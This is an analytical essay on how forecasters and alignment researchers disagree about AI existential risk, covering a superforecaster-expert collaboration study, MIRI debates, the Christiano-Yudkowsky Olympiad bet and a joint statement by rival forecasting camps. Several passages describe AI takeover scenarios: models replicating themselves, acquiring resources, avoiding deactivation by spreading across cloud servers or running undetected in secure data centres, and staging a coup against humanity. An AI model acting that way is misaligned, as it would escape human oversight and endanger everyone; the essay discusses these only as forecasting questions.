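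That number is meaningful only in comparison with the most Alice could learn. If an infallible oracle told her whether the catastrophe would happen, her expected gain would be about 0.217. Her question about AI that copies itself was worth about 2% of that, which made it as good as some of the concerned group's best questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code, *adversarial-collab*, includes an example of a question that had zero value for a sceptic called Eve. She gave a 3% chance of catastrophe and would still have given 3% after a series of costly AI-assisted cyberattacks.

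### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination is how much two people can expect the answer to a question, C, to reduce their disagreement about U. The study measures their disagreement as D(a, b) + D(b, a), where *a* and *b* are their estimates of U, and subtracts the disagreement they can expect after learning the answer to C. The result is positive if they should end up closer together and negative if they should end up further apart.

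The best question on this measure was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". It was the most unifying question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The report works through the figures for the pair with the median result, Blake and Yael.

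| | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe by 2100, now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a yes is, so the method uses a compromise between their odds, equivalent to a probability of 22.17%. With that figure as the weight, their disagreement on the logarithmic scale falls from about 0.493 to 0.466, or by 5.35%. The report's headline finding that the best crux would close about 5% of the gap comes from this calculation.

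Rosenberg and colleagues also report the result as a fall of 1.22 percentage points, which they seem to have calculated as 5.35% of 22.7. But averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7 points, a fall of about 1.0. The difference is too small to affect their conclusion.

### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

A consistent forecaster cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction. If Yael expected to be less worried by 2030, she should already be less worried. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore average to her present one, and they do, since 31.5% of 30.5 plus 68.5% of 19.4 is 22.9. The same applies to Blake.

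So if Blake and Yael agreed on the chance of a yes, the expected gap between them in percentage points would not shrink. It shrinks by one point only because the compromise puts the chance of a yes below Yael's estimate, and a no would reassure her. One sceptic discovered the same principle independently after guessing that they had a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. They realised that the forecast might already be too low and raised it.

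Answering one question can close nearly the whole gap if the dispute comes down to a single prediction. In another of the report's examples, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ only because Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove 99% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that real opponents are unlikely to have such a question, because if they did "they would already disagree less." This is plausible, but probability theory doesn't require it.

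The limits were much tighter for the groups in the study. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, or more than a 0.5% chance of raising it to 20%. Most of the expected convergence therefore had to come from the concerned group. That would have required a question about an event whose absence by 2030 would reassure them almost completely, and none of the questions came close. If METR found nothing by 2030, the median concerned participant would still put the risk at 22.8%, because 70 years of the century would remain.

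The METR question also shows that people can converge mainly because one side changes its estimate. Most of the expected convergence came from concerned people lowering their estimates after a no. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance. Some concerned people did not see a yes as bad news, because they thought it would show that the tests worked and had caught the danger in time.

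### Questions about whom to trust

Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimates had halved. The five include Paul Christiano and Nate Soares.

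The question about alignment researchers was also the one most likely to drive the groups apart, increasing the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not have changed their estimates at all. Gus explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if they changed their minds, that alone would not be a reason for him to change his. Participants were probably assuming that anything that persuaded people they trusted would persuade them too, rather than saying they would copy their peers.

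Several popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median participant in either group would not have changed their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, if the US government required testing before AI systems were deployed, or if AI risk became a partisan issue. A question about explosive growth, defined as world output at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, was more informative for the concerned group than any question about 2030, but its deadline is 2070. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that such AI had arrived.

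### The next thousand years

The third hypothesis was that the groups had different expectations about the more distant future, and here the study found its most surprising agreement. It asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, at least halves the population, or brings typical human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. These were the median answers:

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
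|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics' first three figures add up to nearly 40% rather than 30% because medians need not come from the same person. The groups also agreed that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%.

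But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay after AI surpassed people at most mental work. Some important tasks might still need humans, as had happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and people might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems.

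The thousand-year forecasts show that these sceptics did not trust AI to turn out well. Many of them considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". But the groups disagree about more than dates. Their estimates of the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction this century differed by a factor of hundreds. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics gave 1% and the other group gave 32%. The agreement in the thousand-year forecasts depends on including outcomes well short of extinction, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries.

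The 2450 figure is especially hard to interpret. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people deferred to AI advisers that served them well, or gradually turned themselves into machines. Two people who expect much the same future could therefore give dates centuries apart. Some participants also did not think displacement would necessarily be bad.

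### Different starting points

The fourth hypothesis was that the groups had deeper disagreements not specific to AI. Sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about it usually fail. Concerned participants started from what happened to large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

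Karger thinks the study produced significant evidence for this hypothesis, but the evidence comes mostly from reading what participants wrote about AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that nobody can call trust in long theoretical arguments a general worldview until they know whether the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If its members trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter offered the innocent explanation that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to repeat the exercise on other topics, which could help distinguish these explanations.

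### Who took part and who paid

With 11 people in each group, one person can change a median. Rosenberg and colleagues tested their rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the originals. The concerned group's top two questions stayed near the top, but the order of most others was largely noise.

The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question asked about two escalating disasters caused by AI, the second killing at least 100,000 people or causing at least $10 billion in damage. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that such events would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their median forecast if the disasters didn't happen. One person said 90% and another said 6%. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but some then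 lowered their estimates because of policy news.

The way participants were chosen limits what we can conclude from the sceptics' resistance. In the comments on the Institute's summary, a superforecaster from the 2022 tournament argued that if smart, careful people spend many hours on a complicated argument and remain unpersuaded, its supporters should trust it less. A participant in the eight-week study replied that the organisers had chosen these superforecasters specifically because they disagreed, so failing to persuade them was much weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics thought it was still some evidence, because close study could have exposed flaws in the sceptics' earlier reasoning. This seems fair, and it also applies to the concerned participants, most of whom hardly changed their views in response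 to the sceptics' arguments.

Open Philanthropy paid for the study, recommended reading and participants, and supplied one of the visiting experts. Its researchers would also judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Although the foundation is a major funder of work on AI risk, the main result gives little sign that it tilted the study towards the concerned side, since the sceptics had more exposure to the case for concern and stayed sceptical. The foundation's influence more likely affected who argued that case, and researchers outside its circle might have argued it differently.

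The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the earlier report referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

### The scores so far

Most of the study's questions run until 2030, so nobody can yet say which 11-person group forecasts better. But 38 of the near-term questions in the 2022 tournament had answers by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall.

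Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results language models achieved on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
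| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters had also expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. These results are a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' views on the speed of AI progress. They are a weaker reason to discount their views on the danger, since someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep it under control.

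Forecasts on one question in the eight-week study support that caution. Participants estimated the chance that AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, any Millennium Prize problem or any of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so here the less worried group expected more of AI. A solution would also do little to alarm the sceptics, whose median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI succeeded by 2030 and 0.10% if it did not.

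The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains why the panel surveys the same people repeatedly. Between two earlier surveys, the median date for AGI moved from 2061 to 2047, and it is unclear how much of that change was a response to real progress. A fixed panel shows how each person's forecasts change and, once the outcomes are known, which experts changed theirs for good reason. It cannot show whether an opponent's argument changed anyone's mind. Testing that would take another study that pairs opponents.

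The question about METR remains the study's best crux, and the incidents with AI agents in 2026 make the sceptics' 1% look too low. But a break-in alone does not settle the question, because an evaluator must conclude that leading models have all three abilities, under real conditions or in a close simulation of them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post pointed out that much depends on what the third, avoiding deactivation, means. It could mean renting servers from several cloud companies so that a new copy starts whenever someone shuts one down, or breaking into secure computing centres and running there undetected, which is far harder. Unless the judges choose between these readings in advance, the two groups could disagree in 2030 about whether the crux had come true.

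## Long arguments between alignment researchers who know each other well

Some alignment researchers have argued with one another for more than a decade. They have read the same essays, they use the same terms, and a few have worked together, so unfamiliarity can't explain much of their remaining disagreement. Its persistence suggests that discussion alone can't settle disagreements about AI risk.

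These researchers at first knew less about one another than one might expect. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* transcribes an October 2013 meeting with Yudkowsky and a colleague from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Holden Karnofsky, who had called the meeting, said that he often complained about MIRI's strategy to Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, but admitted that he didn't really know what its staff were doing or why. Years later, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* still described many of Christiano's disagreements with MIRI as messy and imprecise.

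### The conversations of 2021

MIRI made a much longer attempt in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a series of typed chats published as transcripts. Yudkowsky argued with Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and others, and colleagues such as Soares and Rob Bensinger joined in. They discussed how hard alignment is and how suddenly AI would go from roughly human-level to far more capable ("takeoff"). They also argued about precedents, including the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, the Manhattan Project and the game-playing program AlphaZero. The last transcript appeared in February 2022, and the participants then took questions from readers.

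One exchange, about two minutes long, shows how these conversations could stall. Christiano asked why a civilisation of AIs working on its own would make almost no progress and then suddenly progress very fast. Yudkowsky said this sounded like asking for early predictions about global warming at the *Homo erectus* stage. He added that Christiano would have reasons for calling the comparison unfair, but that he didn't share those reasons. Christiano replied that he understood neither the objection nor the comparison, and that he expected AI to improve gradually on things people can measure, such as how long a task takes. Yudkowsky said that at a high enough level things go "whooosh", as they did when humans emerged from earlier hominids. Christiano replied that people could also measure how well AI makes further AI progress without human help.

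A reader commented that Christiano and Yudkowsky were talking past each other because they never looked for a mathematical model with the features each thought important. In one such model, AI's output equals 10 divided by the number of years left before some date. Output is 1 when ten years remain, 10 when one year remains and 120 when one month remains. The curve has no jumps, so Christiano could measure it all the way, but nearly all the growth comes in the last year, which is Yudkowsky's "whooosh". With a shared model, Yudkowsky could have said what he expected Christiano's measurements to show at each stage.

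They also differed about what counts as evidence. In a session with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Bensinger said he was confused by the argument that takeoff will be slow because innovations almost always have a low impact. He said that an undiscovered algorithm that can do scientific research as well as people, without vast computing power, either exists or doesn't, and he did not see how the usual impact of innovations was relevant to that. Someone who relies on historical averages would answer that they are the best guide available until somebody finds such an algorithm.

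### One misunderstanding cleared up

After the series ended, a reader asked why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one coherent picture of the future, his "mainline", while the others offered statements that were merely "not absurd". Christiano answered that he thinks in terms of many possible futures, and that neat stories that fit everything usually turn out badly. Shah agreed and wondered why anyone would choose to reason from a single hypothesis.

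Soares thought they had misunderstood the complaint. People who describe the future by its separate features can combine features that are incompatible, like someone who claims to imagine a number that is both odd and even. They can catch this mistake by describing at least one complete example. Soares thought almost nobody did this for hopeful futures, and he asked Shah to describe one to Yudkowsky in great detail the next time they talked. After another reader explained the technique at more length, Shah agreed it was useful, though he would not have called it a "mainline".

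A handful of comments had therefore resolved a misunderstanding about a word, but Christiano suspected that a real disagreement lay behind it. He guessed that Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across all plausible futures. On this account, when someone describes a hopeful future, Yudkowsky notices where it breaks one of these regularities and calls it improbable, while the other person sees it as one scenario among many, unlikely only in the way that every detailed scenario is. If Christiano is right, adding detail would only give Yudkowsky more to object to, and the two sides would need to argue about the regularities themselves.

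The conversations also drove some participants further apart. Ngo pressed Yudkowsky to make predictions in advance instead of explaining things afterwards. Ngo later wrote that Yudkowsky seemed confused about why this mattered to him, which made him trust Yudkowsky's intuitions less. This was a reasonable response to what he had learned.

### Nineteen agreements

In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*), but he soon followed it with a long, serious list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied with his own list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022).

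Christiano begins by listing 19 points of agreement. He thinks that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. Once AI has large effects on the world, he expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, possibly months. He also thinks that no existing alignment plan is likely to work without a lot of revision, and that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it in time. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject several of these claims, as would many of the sceptics in the eight-week study.

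Even so, the two men reached very different conclusions. In the comments, Christiano put the risk of losing control to AI at "more like 20% than 99.99%". He agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But one of his main objections is that Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant people could learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Many of his other objections are about confidence and method. For example, he argues that MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that accepts correction is little evidence that nobody can build such an AI.

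Christiano's list shows where he and Yudkowsky differ more clearly than the transcripts do. However, Christiano states most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so a reader who sides with Yudkowsky often doesn't learn the reasons behind them. The list did not end the dispute, and the later *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats the two men as representatives of lasting camps.

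The comments also suggest that the published arguments understate how much people disagree. One reader had privately written a similar list and was pleased that it matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would keep such a list private. Several people told him that his scorn for others' proposals had made them afraid to post, though the reader who wrote the list also gave other reasons.

### Soares's case against more discussion

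In February 2023 Soares explained why he no longer tried to resolve old disagreements with other leaders of the field. He estimated, with little confidence in his figures, that he had spent about 100 hours (possibly anywhere from 50 to 200) trying to reach agreement with Christiano. He put the time at about 40 hours with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson, all of whom worked at Open Philanthropy. He had tried plain argument, discussion with a facilitator, slow written exchanges and live written debate, but none of these methods noticeably sped up the process.

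He concluded that another hour with someone like Christiano was not worth the time. He argued that established researchers already agree about most things that anyone can easily test, so their remaining disagreements come from deep differences in how they see the world. *List of disagreements in AI safety* similarly traces many of these disputes to intuitions that are hard for others to change, but adds that some may be confusions about definitions.

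Soares thought that arguing had some uses. Writing down a view helps the writer refine it and can attract readers who want to work on it. Occasional debate with an opponent exposes weak or badly explained arguments and may produce small shifts that add up over time. He found that his arguments regularly persuaded people, but rarely the people he had aimed them at.

The evidence for this conclusion is Soares's memory of conversations with about half a dozen people, most of them from the same foundation. He had picked people whose views were far from his own. Nobody recorded their estimates before and after, and since Soares took part in every conversation, the failures could be due to his explanations, his stubbornness or theirs. He acknowledges much of this, and says Christiano should consider that Soares may be the entrenched one.

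The eight-week study makes Soares's conclusion more credible because it recorded forecasts, involved different people and also found little change. Together they suggest that more hours of discussion seldom bring committed opponents to agreement. They provide weaker evidence about people who are not yet committed, and none about whether the discussions improved understanding, which Soares did not try to measure.

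Soares recommends that researchers get on with their own work unless it is "burning the commons", that is, harming everyone else's prospects. This exception may cover the most important disputes, because the parties often disagree about whether a company's or a laboratory's work does such harm. Soares thinks that building superintelligence would endanger everyone, so he could hardly advise people to leave its builders alone. And if he and Christiano both stop arguing, whichever of them is mistaken will stay mistaken until events prove him wrong, which both think may happen too late.

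### Is lasting disagreement evidence against the field?

One commenter thought Soares's post explained why machine-learning engineers ignore arguments for a high P(doom). From a distance, the engineers see a field that has disagreed about basic questions for years, whose theories make few distinctive predictions, and that would carry on however well someone refuted any part of it. The commenter took this as real evidence of a problem with how the field reasons.

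Others answered that scientists in every field are hard to persuade. The commenter replied that alignment is worse off than most fields because its researchers have not yet agreed on what good work looks like, and predicted that they would eventually discard more than 80% of the field's work. Another reader disputed the claim that no criticism could end the field, writing that MIRI would throw a party and close if someone convincingly refuted the idea that AI won't have human-friendly values by default.

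Outsiders have reason to doubt any particular theory from a field in this state. But they can't infer from the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky that the risk is small, because the less worried of the two put it at about 20%. To conclude that, they would need a reason to doubt the premises both men share. Another commenter offered one, arguing that if people on a forum are better at finding arguments for doom than arguments against it, its members could all be misled in the same direction, and no amount of debate among them would reveal the mistake. Someone replied that people also find more arguments that the Earth is round than that it is flat, so an imbalance of arguments does not prove bias. Someone has to examine the arguments to tell whether bias explains the imbalance.

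### The Olympiad bet

During their 2021 conversations, Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over four years at some point before the world ended, or a company spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano did not expect a company to spend that much on one model either. He was willing to bet on growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end.

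Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad for their bet. It is an annual contest that gives school students nine hours over two days to solve six hard problems. Christiano at first thought that an AI gold medal was "significantly more than 5 years away", but he raised his estimate of its likelihood after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), he gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold, which they later treated as exactly 16%.

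They staked credibility instead of money. Suppose an onlooker trusts both men equally, and Christiano gives an event an 8% chance while the other man gives it 16%. If the event happens, the onlooker should trust the other man twice as much as Christiano, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano soon stopped recommending that onlookers update this way, because neither man had thought about the question very carefully. Neither expected an AI to win. One reader gave it 30%, and another found a prediction market at 58% and bet it down to 40%.

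In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. Both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Christiano had already said on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would accept a credible public announcement. He confirmed the result, which meant that Yudkowsky had won. But neither model solved the sixth problem, so the result did not contradict Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wrote in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that the outcome was not "super clear cut".

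In 2022, a commenter on the bet who had sat on the jury of a harder competition warned that in some years an AI could score 35 points without coming close to solving a difficult sixth problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the contest had little chance of showing anything new, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), a reader noted that on one difficulty scale no contest in the previous 20 years had contained five problems that easy.

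Before the contest, Christiano explained why his forecast might have been too low. He thought people overestimate the difficulty of tasks in subjects they know well, and he had wanted to stay consistent with his first answer. He thought a more important reason was that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought a traditional theorem-proving program might get lucky in an easy year, and that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. Language models won gold but failed on that kind of problem.

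The bet could not settle the larger dispute, as Christiano had said when he announced it. He and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for proving theorems. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested too little in the subject for it to test whether progress is smooth where many of them compete. He knew of more revealing questions, but the two could not find one on which they clearly disagreed. Yet he said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, with smaller changes if the hardest problem remained unsolved. Those would be large changes for a bet he considered mostly a test of one intuition. When the result came in, one reader admitted to having lost track of the original disagreement.

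A reader of the 2021 conversations had raised a more basic doubt, suspecting that Christiano would carry on with the same research even if he adopted Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. In that case, a decisive bet would have changed little besides the two men's reputations.

The Olympiad bet soon came up in other arguments. In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a 2025 proposal to hand alignment research over to AI, Yudkowsky criticised Open Philanthropy for a "doctrine" that AGI would arrive in 2050. A defender replied that Cotra's report for the foundation had given a 15% chance of AGI before 2036, and that Yudkowsky had never published concrete predictions of his own. Someone else cited the bet, which Yudkowsky was by then likely to win, but others objected that it was not comparable with a forecast of AGI.

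Elsewhere in the same discussion, people made more progress. Yudkowsky had asked how an AI could learn to give good advice on alignment if the people who trained it could not tell good advice from bad. Another participant summarised the proposal, and its author accepted the summary as "roughly right" and corrected it. The author then suggested that the crux was whether an AI that imitates how people improve their opinions would do as well as people who were given much more time. They did not reach agreement, but they now had a narrower question than whether the proposal would work.

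### The arguments over the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the general public, which fits Soares's view that arguments persuade bystanders. Other alignment researchers also reviewed the book, and one of the resulting quarrels involved a clear misunderstanding.

The philosopher William MacAskill published a short, critical review. Bensinger answered it in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which described MacAskill as more or less calling on governments to sit back while companies built superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he did not believe this. He puts the risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, depending on the definition, and wants to try almost everything that might reduce it, including ways to slow AI down at the critical stage. He agreed that he had poorly worded one sentence about controlling computing power,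 and had some sympathy with the complaint that his review did not sound worried enough.

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, had meanwhile asked Bensinger in a private chat how he could have missed the review's statement that the risk of an AI takeover is "enormously important". Bensinger said he had taken it for politeness. He remembered MacAskill as an optimist and thought the phrase might describe a risk of 1 in 10,000. Shlegeris suggested that when someone says things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, people at MIRI often mistake this for a claim that a plan guarantees success. Christiano had opened his list with 19 agreements partly to avoid being misread as saying that everything was fine, but MacAskill's short review had no such safeguard.

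By the end of the chat, Bensinger concluded that MacAskill probably agreed with most of what MIRI cares about, including that the AI companies are irresponsible and that governments might need to slow them down. A few minutes of conversation had corrected an error that could have lasted for years. This weakens Soares's case a little, since even people with a long shared history can hold simple, easily corrected misconceptions about each other. Bensinger still believed that most readers would take the review as he had, while Shlegeris disagreed and reported that AI models had also found Bensinger's summary inaccurate. They could have settled this by asking some readers how they understood the review.

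The underlying disagreement remained. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that only a global halt could make a difference, and that all other safety work would be insufficient even with the help of advanced AI. A reader asked in return how anyone could be confident that such work would be sufficient. That doesn't quite answer MacAskill, who needs to show only that the work reduces the risk. But the exchange shows that each side thinks the other has the burden of proof, which neither had accepted.

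In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris identified the step he rejects in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He has a lot of sympathy with the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. To reach the title's conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares must also assume either that nothing important will change before someone builds it or that the changes won't help. When Shlegeris worked with them, he thought they were assuming the first. He now thinks that he may have misunderstood them and that they assume the second, which the book hardly discusses. In *More Was Possible*, Collier also complained that the book does not fully explain some of its premises. *Contra Collier on IABIED* objects to her review but grants that Scott Alexander's review did a reasonable job of probing the disagreements.

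### Who has changed their mind

Several of these people have changed their views considerably. Shlegeris used to make what he took to be MIRI's argument, until he began to change his mind about the speed of takeoff around 2020. Cotra came to expect powerful AI sooner. According to a comparison in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, by 2025 she thought powerful AI was about five times as likely to arrive by the early 2030s as her 2020 report had implied, although the later forecast was for a less demanding milestone.

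Christiano has also changed his forecast. In 2022 he thought transformative AI would probably not arrive by 2040, but in his November 2026 interview with Patel he warned of a possible AI takeover within a year. He had said when he announced the Olympiad bet that a gold medal would make him expect transformative AI sooner, so events probably explain at least part of the change.

On the whole, these researchers have moved much closer on when powerful AI will arrive than on whether people could survive building it. New models provide evidence about timing every few months. Soares and Christiano still disagree about whether anyone can align a superintelligence, and evidence on that question is much harder to get because nobody has built one.

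## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In 2025, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* issued a joint statement listing eleven points on which they already agreed. This was a more modest aim than that of Christiano, Soares and Yudkowsky, who spent years trying to change one another's minds.

### From a workshop to a shared draft

The statement began at a closed workshop on the automation of AI research, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held over a day and a half in July 2025. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that the participants, who came from AI companies, government, academia and civil society, easily talked past one another because they pictured this automation differently. Sayash Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini,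 a researcher at Anthropic. They looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

Carlini also talked to members of both groups at the Curve conference and elsewhere. He wrote a first draft from these conversations, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. The result was Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Asterisk magazine published on its blog on 12 November. Kapoor and Narayanan represent *AI as Normal Technology* in it, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Larsen represent *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who had argued against Kapoor and Narayanan in writing, is not an author.

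### The eleven points

Five of the points are forecasts. Each side attached its own reading to them.

| Shared forecast | The *AI 2027* authors add | Kapoor and Narayanan add |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists | It may stop being normal somewhat earlier | The framework may stay useful if strong AGI arrives gradually |
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | It will more likely than not arrive in that time | Its arrival would mean that their view had failed or was no longer useful |
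| AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | Some benchmarks show how close AI is to automating AI research | People will still outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | They agree "only barely", and expect someone to fix the failures within about 10 years | The failures will probably last much longer |
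| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | The most important technology ever developed will follow very rapidly | AI will spread slowly, like earlier general-purpose technologies |

The other six points mostly concern policy. All five authors think that alignment is unsolved and that research on it deserves investment. They would not let today's AI control critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures and undergo independent audits, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They say governments need enough technical expertise to follow the industry. They also consider the spread of AI through the economy generally good. They agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

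### What a definition of "strong AGI" achieved

The joint statement defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, generalise, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. It could do virtually everything people do, as well as they do but faster and cheaper. The statement calls this "humans in the cloud".

Suppose that, without this definition, Narayanan says life would go on much as before if a company announced AGI next year, meaning a model that beats people at exams and coding tests. Kokotajlo objects because he is thinking of a system that could do any job. They may not disagree at all, and stating the definition would take one sentence and make that clear.

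The definition of strong AGI also largely explains the agreement. Normally, when AI automates a task, people move to tasks it can't do, and those tasks limit how fast everything else can go. Strong AGI leaves no such tasks, so it could hardly be a normal technology. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* therefore agree about what would happen if strong AGI arrived soon, but not about whether it will.

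Kapoor and Narayanan think that no laboratory will produce strong AGI by building larger language models. They believe AGI depends on an AI's environment as well as its design, so it would have to develop through contact with the real world, which would determine how fast it develops. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think AI progress will speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. At the time of the statement, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, respectively. The two sides would still disagree if they defined their terms better. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that strong AGI within a decade would prove their view wrong, which helps answer critics who suspected that calling AI "normal" ruled out almost nothing.

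### Where the agreement is thin

The two sides largely agree about what scores AI will reach on benchmarks but disagree about what those scores mean. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't properly measure the ability they are supposed to measure. An AI might fix the software faults in SWE-Bench, a set of real programming problems, better than any person and still be unable to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmark performance and real-world ability but considers it smaller, and treats RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks, as important evidence. Both sides expect a model to saturate RE-Bench, but only *AI 2027* would see that as cause for alarm.

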